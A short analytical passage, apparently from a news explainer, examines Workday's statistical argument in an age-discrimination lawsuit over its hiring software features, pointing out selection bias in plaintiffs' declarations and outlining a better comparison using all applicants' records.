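Another of Workday's arguments resembles a natural experiment. Workday compares 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not, and says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes in both groups, rejection or silence. But the declarations come from people suing over rejections, who will mostly describe rejections, and not from everyone who applied. If a feature raised older applicants' rejection rate from 80 to 90 percent, the declarations would look the same with or without it.

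A better test would use records of all applicants, including those who were hired. It would measure how the gap between older and younger applicants changed when an employer turned a feature on, then compare that with the change over the same period at employers that did not turn it on. This would still require assuming that the gaps would otherwise have moved in parallel, and it would require applicants' ages, which are missing. The court will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.
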